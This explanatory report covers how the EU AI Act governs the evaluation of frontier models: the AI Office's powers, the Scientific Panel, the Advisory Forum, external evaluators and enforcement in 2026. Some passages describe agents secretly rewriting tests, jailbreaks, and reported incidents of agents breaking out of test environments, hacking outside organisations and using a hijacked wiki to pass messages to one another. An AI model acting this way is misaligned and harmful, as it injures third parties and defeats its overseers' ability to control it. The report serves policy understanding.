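# Evaluating frontier AI models in the European Union: public bodies, expert panels and external evaluators

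## What does it mean to evaluate a frontier model, and who in the EU takes part?

Evaluating an AI model means testing it to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its protections hold. With the most capable models, called frontier models, testers mostly check whether the model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers run such tests themselves and increasingly bring in outsiders to run more. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising those developers.

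The Commission does this work through its AI Office. The Office cannot do all the testing alone, so it draws on a panel of scientists, a forum of interested parties, contractors, and evaluators that the AI companies engage.

Evaluation is narrower than risk assessment, though the Act requires both. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a risk assessment as setting out which harms are possible, how likely and severe they are, and which of them an organisation will accept, and an evaluation as checking by experiment whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. For example, a company might judge in a risk assessment that its model could help a novice attack a hospital's computers. An evaluation would test the model on a copy of such a network to see how far it got.

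### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks competently, and other firms can build it into many products. This is the core of the legal definition in *Article 51*, from the copy of the EU AI Act that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes online. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping and has not yet put on the market.

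The European Commission has added a numerical threshold to this rather loose description. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset takes about that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too specialised to count, and one below it may be general enough.

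The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Its headquarters can be anywhere. The European Commission's *Article 3* also covers public authorities and other bodies, though in practice the providers that matter here are companies.

Some GPAI models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread at scale as other products build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Four such risks get special attention in EU practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.

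The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary GPAI model. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but it is useful as a trigger because a developer can know it before anyone has tested the model. A provider whose model passes the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

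The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the panel of scientists. The Commission says it looks beyond compute because a smaller model can be dangerous if it has many users, or if it has scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. It adds that for now only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

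The 10^25 threshold may change. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models wrote them with roughly 5 to 15 providers in mind. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they questioned how long the threshold would remain suitable. The Commission can change it without a new act of parliament, and must do so when technical progress requires it.

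### What the tests measure

Those safety rules form one chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to test a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (roughly, what its tools and permissions let it do) and effects. Four kinds of test come up repeatedly.

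A capability test measures how well a model can perform a task at its best. For example, the tester might give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer network and count how many machines it takes over. A low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability if the tester made little effort to bring out its best performance. This problem is known as under-elicitation, and the Code requires signatories to allow for it when they set their safety margins.

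A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is given the impossible task of making a program pass a set of checks. The tester counts how often the agent admits failure and how often it secretly rewrites the checks. A capability score alone would be misleading, because a model may be able to cheat but rarely do it. Testers sometimes find such behaviour when they aren't looking for it. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published accounts of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

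A safeguard test checks a model's protections, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter that blocks certain answers. A tester might ask for instructions to make a nerve agent, get a refusal, and then spend two days trying to trick the model into answering (a "jailbreak"). The test measures how often the tricks work, or how much skill and time they take. If outsiders can retrain the model, the test should include fine-tuning attacks, which use a little extra training to remove the refusals.

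A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to people's abilities. In a typical design, one group of novices plans a laboratory procedure using the model and the internet, while a second group uses only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. A quiz cannot measure this, because a model that answers virology questions well may still add little to what a beginner could find in a textbook, or it may be an excellent tutor. But uplift studies are slow, and their results soon become outdated. By the time the researchers finish, a better model may be available, the participants may be more practised at using AI, and even the group without the model may have better tools.

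Results from different testers are hard to compare. El Filali and Bedar point out that details as small as the spacing in a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that an agent's apparent failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test environment. So two competent evaluators can test the same model for the same ability and get different results. A regulator who receives only the final score can't tell why, which is one reason the Code requires signatories to report how they ran each test and to attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

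### Black-box and white-box access

What an evaluator can find also depends on the access the provider gives. With black-box access, the evaluator sends text to the model and reads its output, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can look inside the model at its parameters, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change to any parameter would alter the output.

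The wide range of access between these is sometimes called grey-box access. An evaluator may get the model's logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word) or its chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer). They may also get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. This version is valuable because when the standard model refuses a request, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it has the dangerous knowledge.

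In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that black-box testing is not enough, because some risks stay hidden until someone studies the model's internals. The Code partly addresses this concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), adequate access under the Code may include activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, along with the model versions that have the fewest safety measures. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because anyone can run the model if its parameters leak.

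### The public bodies

The Commission shares enforcement of the Act with the member states, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes as a hybrid model. For GPAI models, though, the power sits in Brussels. These are the bodies involved:

- The **AI Office**, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of GPAI models.
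- The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission; the AI Office must consult it before it evaluates a model.
- The **Scientific Panel** consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can send it qualified alerts.
- The **Advisory Forum** brings in industry, small firms, civil society and academia, and gives advice on the Act as a whole.
- **National authorities** enforce most of the rules for other AI products, such as software that screens job applicants.

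### Three roles for an outside evaluator

An external evaluator is any person or organisation outside the provider that tests its model or checks its safety claims. In the EU, an external evaluator can work for the provider or for the regulator, the Commission, which has two ways of bringing one in.

A provider-engaged evaluator works under an agreement with the provider whose model it tests, usually because the provider has signed the Code and needs an outside assessment. The provider normally pays. As far as confidentiality terms allow, it includes any report from the evaluator in the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before they place a model on the market. The AI Office therefore receives the evaluator's work through the provider.

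A Commission contractor wins a public tender and works for the AI Office. It may build tests or assess risks without working with a company's unreleased model. One such tender, for technical assistance on AI safety, includes a separate lot on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when a provider's documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission can appoint an expert to carry out a particular evaluation on its behalf. Members of the Scientific Panel are eligible, as are other experts who meet the same criteria. The article contains nothing about pay, but the Commission presumably pays the expert, who is acting for it.

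| Role | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-engaged evaluator | The provider | Normally the provider | The provider, which passes available reports to the AI Office |
| Commission contractor | The Commission, after a tender | The Commission | The AI Office |
| Appointed expert | The Commission, for one evaluation | Presumably the Commission | The AI Office |

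The European Commission treats these roles as separate, though they are easy to confuse because the same small community of specialists could fill all of them. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an AI Office workshop on the independence and qualifications of provider-engaged evaluators, with a disclaimer that the discussion would not cover the requirements for the Scientific Panel or for experts under Article 92.

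Embedded evaluation is a form of access that evaluators in any of the three roles can have. The evaluator works with the provider for an extended period, almost as an employee would, and can use internal models, read internal documents and talk to staff. A company could invite an embedded team of its own choosing, and in principle a contractor or an appointed expert could also work this way.

### How the rules arrived

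- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties of GPAI providers begin to apply.
- **1 June 2026:** The Commission announces the members of the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains its enforcement powers over GPAI providers, including fines.
- **2 August 2027:** Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply as well.

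Providers had been under a duty to evaluate for ten months before the expert bodies had any members. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) states that members serve two-year terms, and they had two months before enforcement began. The AI Office had promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories who fell short of the Code as acting in good faith. As of December 2026, enforcement is four months old, so there is very little practice to judge it by. Legislators have already revised the Act once, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law of July 2026 that responded largely to delays in another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems.

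### A duty to evaluate, with the details left open

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article does not name any tests or set a pass mark, and it does not require anyone outside the company to take part. Its demands for standardised and state-of-the-art methods are in tension, since a standard takes years to agree and the state of the art in AI testing can change within months.

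El Filali and Bedar criticise the Act for making evaluation compulsory without fixing what it technically means, which leaves providers to define their own obligation. But they also see why legislators held back, since detailed rules would soon be obsolete. For example, leading models have now effectively solved MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. If the Act had named MMLU, providers would still be running a test that no longer distinguishes between frontier models.

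The Code supplies part of the missing detail, but signing is voluntary, and Meta, for example, had declined as of January 2026. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, a provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission then has to decide whether that provider's tests were state of the art. For this it needs people who know current good testing practice and can repeat a test if necessary. The text of the Act cannot supply that knowledge, so the Commission's judgment depends heavily on whom it employs, appoints and hires, and on how far it can trust the evaluators that providers choose.

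A binding duty of this kind is rare, even a loosely worded one. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a group that includes the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample lacked the power to act on their findings. By contrast, the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

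## What can the AI Office demand, test and order?

The Commission can ask the provider of a GPAI model for information, test the model, order changes and impose a fine. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out these powers, roughly in the order the Commission would use them. The AI Office investigates, while the Commission makes most of the formal decisions.

Since 2025 the Office has held informal talks with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these talks technical compliance dialogues and describes them as its first tool of choice, keeping its formal powers for cases that the talks do not settle. The formal powers are stronger because Article 101 penalises an incomplete answer to an official request but not one given in an informal talk.

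### Requests for information

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act already obliges it to draw up, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not need to suspect the provider of anything first. If a company reported only the final score of a hacking test, for example, the AI Office could ask for the full record of what the model did.

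A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply. It can do so through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for any errors in what they send. The Commission can also send a request when the Scientific Panel needs the information for its work.

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The Act provides for this dialogue, which is more formal than the compliance talks, but does not give providers a right to it. Before an evaluation, the dialogue covers the provider's internal tests, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk.

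### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after it has requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. It can investigate a model with systemic risk without that step, for instance after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board in both cases, but the Board cannot veto an evaluation. When the European Commission requests access, it must tell the provider why, set a deadline and warn about fines.

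Article 92 describes access only briefly. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside software sends input to a model and receives its output, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules, provides the details. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

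The procedural rules allow the Commission to request full white-box access for the AI Office, not just API access, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can request the model's parameters, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

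Two smaller provisions address ways a provider could make access useless. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the connection. Otherwise a provider could give testers access but allow so few queries an hour that a test would take months. The Commission can also order the provider to stop logging what the testers do. A provider that kept such logs could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

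The Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on a draft of these rules in April 2026 and supported the broad access powers, which it regarded as clarifying the Act. A provider might argue that they extend the Act, since Article 92 doesn't mention parameters or employee-level access. That argument seems fairly weak to me because the Act's wording is so open, but no court has considered it.

### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

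The Commission can find independent experts to carry out an evaluation in several ways. It normally issues an open call, from which it can build a standing list and later pick people without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. A firm that wins a tender could therefore be both a contractor and an appointed expert.

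When it judges an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. The Commission will probably need that discretion, because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

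Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate information security throughout the appointment. The provider can object in writing that an expert lacks the necessary independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

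### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request corrective measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

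The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if it has first carried out an Article 92 evaluation and that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Documents, press reports and the provider's own admissions are not enough, however alarming. So if the AI Office cannot run a convincing test, or find someone who can, it loses the most obvious means of making a model safer.

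There are ways around this. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer to take steps, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. Article 93 also doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model. Oddly, the harshest measures have the loosest written condition, though the Commission would still have to show that they were necessary.

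The effect a recall could have depends on how the company distributes its model. A company that runs the model only on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours, but once people have downloaded the parameters, nobody can get all the copies back.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might well challenge the legal basis of such an order.

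### Fines and the provider's defence

A fine can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds:

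- breaking the Act's rules
- failing to answer an information request, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation

The last three explain why it makes little difference that the Act speaks of "requests". The Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. It also receives the documents from the Commission's file that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the complete documents, provided they don't share the contents. They cannot see internal papers of the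 Commission, the AI Board, the Advisory Forum or the Scientific Panel.

The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. An information request, a request for model access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is before the EU's Court of Justice. The industry replaces its flagship models several times a year, so the provider may have retired the model in question by the time a case ends. A fine is therefore likely to work better as a deterrent than as a way of dealing with a present danger.

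### What the 2026 amendment changed

The simplification law of July 2026 did not change Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. Its main effect for the AI Office concerned AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a GPAI model.

The European Union made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also became solely responsible for supervising AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including AI in products such as medical devices and AI that the police provide for their own use.

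The Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs it. It can order a company to preserve documents. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The articles on models provide for neither inspections nor daily penalties. The Office can impose a large fine on a provider that refuses access to a model, but it cannot go in and get access itself.

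The difference may matter less than it seems, since the leading model developers also sell their own chatbots and the Office now supervises both. But the Office can inspect only premises inside the EU, and most frontier developers do their research elsewhere. Member states were also wary of a powerful central office. During negotiations on the law, Stieffatre reported in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* that a draft from the national governments would reduce the Office's freedom in exchange for a firmer legal basis for its investigations.

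The amendment also added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, and the law's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Both are subject to the EU's normal budget process, so neither guarantees a particular sum.

### Staff, money and scientific support

The AI Office employs more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission says the Office also has units for robotics, innovation policy and AI in health.

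The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which matter most here, together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Filling every post would bring the total to roughly 110.

Filling these posts may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the Office earlier, when it had about 125 staff. The Office had hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds and attracted people from Google, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. But it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed. The newly advertised posts are contract positions, although the amendment calls for permanent staff. EU staff rules also tie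 pay to grade and experience, so the Office has little room to match an offer from an AI company.

Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That figure is only roughly comparable with the planned 110, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the Act. But the recommendation predates the final amendment, which gave the Office more products to supervise.

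The European Commission says the Office has the structures and competencies it needs to use its powers, but this is hard to check because the statement gives no figures for budget or computing power. Computing power may be less of a problem than skilled staff, since the Commission can ask to run its tests on the provider's own machines but would find it harder to borrow specialists. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledged that some models have become so capable that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and time.

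Some of the AI Office's expertise comes from elsewhere in the Commission. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated a worldwide pool of experts who worked on methods for classifying models. The work produced six reports on subjects such as compute thresholds, how to tell when a modified model counts as a new one, and the use of safety benchmarks in assessing systemic risk. It also informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers the rules cover. This work helps the Office decide whether a model falls under the Act, but the Office still needs staff who can test models, and it also relies on contractors for testing.

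Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even with more staff, the Office would still depend on companies' own ideas of what counts as safe and when a test is conclusive. Her example is a capability test of GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could make the opposite choice and report a much lower score. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points where such judgments arise and require providers to explain their decision at each one. That would make results easier to compare, though the Office would still need someone with the expertise to recognise a poor explanation.

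### Enforcement so far

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

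The AI Office made its first formal move within a month of gaining these powers. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen later confirmed that some of the recipients were Chinese.

The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that the companies needed to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern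 mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission demanded information directly from the two companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying reporting by Euronews, said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

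According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item of 25 November, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, meaning that it had got out of the environment set up to confine it. It also asked whether any of these cases had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. Virkkunen said the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

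Both companies have replied, and the Commission is assessing their answers, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December. Neither the replies nor the full requests are public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies that could open in December or January. Bloomberg's report of the planned investigations relies on unnamed sources, and the spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

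Serious incidents must be reported without undue delay. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the break-ins, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The answer may depend largely on whether the company was already selling the same model in the EU. If the exemption applied to every test before release, the Commission would have little power over a model at the stage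 when its developer knows least about it.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the AI Office has opened an Article 92 evaluation of any model. The spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which indicates that it has not opened one over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. If it finds the two companies' replies insufficient, it will have grounds for a compliance evaluation. It could also open proceedings that may lead to a fine without testing either company's models, but it would have to test a company's models before ordering that company to reduce a systemic risk.

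## What do the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum do?

The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum give advice and cannot order a provider to do anything. The panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk and help it develop tests. They can also warn the Office about a model, which is one way testing can begin. The Advisory Forum is about three times as large and has a less specific role, advising the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act as a whole.

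Article 68 of the Act establishes the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The European Commission's *Article 67* contains the main rules for the forum.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 68 and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | Article 67 |
| Size | 60, the legal maximum | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones |
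| Who may sit | Independent experts, in a personal capacity | Industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia |
| Who chooses them | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission, after an open call; the Act names the permanent members |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Pay | Only for tasks that the AI Office requests | Article 67 does not provide for any |
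| Independence | No job with an AI provider, and no contract that could affect independence | No such rule, since members represent interests |
| Confidentiality | A signed declaration and the EU's secrecy rules | No specific rule in Article 67 |
| What it may decide | Whether to issue a qualified alert | What advice to give when the Board or the Commission asks |

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission took applications for the Scientific Panel from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The areas include model evaluation, risk assessment, cyberattacks,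 the security of providers' own systems, and ways to measure training compute.

The Commission must appoint to the Scientific Panel at least one national of every member state, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if a suitable candidate applies. It can appoint at most three from any of these countries, and their nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 member states, Norway and Iceland. Another 11 members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from other countries, which can supply at most 12. Seven countries have reached the limit of three, so the rule may have kept out some strong candidates from places with a lot of AI research. Qualified applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member it dismisses.

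Most Scientific Panel members work at universities, and the rest come from bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each member fills in a declaration of interests, which the panel's secretariat publishes. It covers jobs, consulting, advisory boards and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments.

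The ban applies to the expert personally, so it does not clearly exclude, for example, a researcher whose employer tests models for OpenAI. That researcher would still have to disclose the connection, because the form also covers support given to the applicant's organisation. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a stricter rule would exclude many of the people with recent experience of testing frontier models.

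The rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. Members must not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). However, the Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and decides who works on each task. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, which must also agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The panel would therefore depend partly on the AI Office's own staff to organise any work criticising the Office.

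### How the panel works

The AI Office can ask the panel for advice on classifying models, for help with benchmarks and other evaluation methods, or for tools and templates. National authorities can also ask for help with their own enforcement. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether such a request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how much work the panel can handle.

For each task, the Commission consults the chair and can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays these three people if the AI Office requested the task. Other members can reclaim travel costs but receive no fee, although the Commission expects them all to attend meetings and comment on drafts. Members can also start work on their own initiative, which the pay rule does not seem to cover. This is an odd incentive, because an unrequested warning may be the most useful thing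 the panel can give the AI Office.

The panel can hold a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested parties if at least three members ask the chair for one, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions. If the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out an Article 92 evaluation, it must check whether this would compromise any of the member's existing tasks for the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else.

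### Who sits on the forum

The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, FRA (2026), these are the non-permanent members, so the five permanent members bring the total to 179. The permanent members are FRA, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

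Article 67 requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, small firms and larger ones. The forum elects two co-chairs under the same rule. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and it can set up sub-groups on particular questions.

The forum gives opinions and recommendations at the request of the AI Board or the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission has to consult the forum in two cases: when it asks the standards bodies to write a standard for the Act, and when it drafts common specifications, which are technical rules it can adopt if there is no suitable standard. This could eventually give the forum some influence over model testing, because a formal standard for GPAI models would describe how providers can show that they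 comply.

Civil society groups have complained about the forum's late start. In April 2026, ECNL, a non-profit that works on the law affecting civil society, and other organisations wrote to the AI Office (ECNL, 2026). Seven months after applications closed, they still did not know who the members were or when the forum would meet. The delay meant the forum missed the early 2026 discussions on the simplification law and on guidelines for high-risk AI, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026).

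ECNL also objects to the forum's composition. It counted 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth, and asked whether the forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". ECNL has a stake in this, since one of its staff is a member. The Commission may still have met the balance rule, because academics presumably count as non-commercial too. But if the forum decides by majority vote, the non-profits will need other members' votes to get anything adopted.

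### The qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect one of two things:

- The model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- The model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51, so the stricter rules should apply to it.

The threshold for an alert, "reason to suspect", is low. The panel can issue one based on evidence such as a few worrying test results from its own members, even if that evidence would not justify an order to reduce a systemic risk.

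Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without permission from the AI Office. A rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain a provider's documents if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. It can also withhold the documents if it sees a risk to their security.

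The panel needs a simple majority of its members to issue an alert. On a full panel, this appears to mean at least 31 votes, however many members take part. Most voters will not have seen any confidential evidence, because only the rapporteur and the two contributors can read the documents a provider sends. The other members have to rely on what these three can tell them. The panel's rules of procedure may also provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. This could make a majority easier to reach, because most members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

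The alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu. The panel sends it through a secure online channel that the AI Office provides, and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can close the alert or use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. It must inform the AI Board before it acts, and the secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk.

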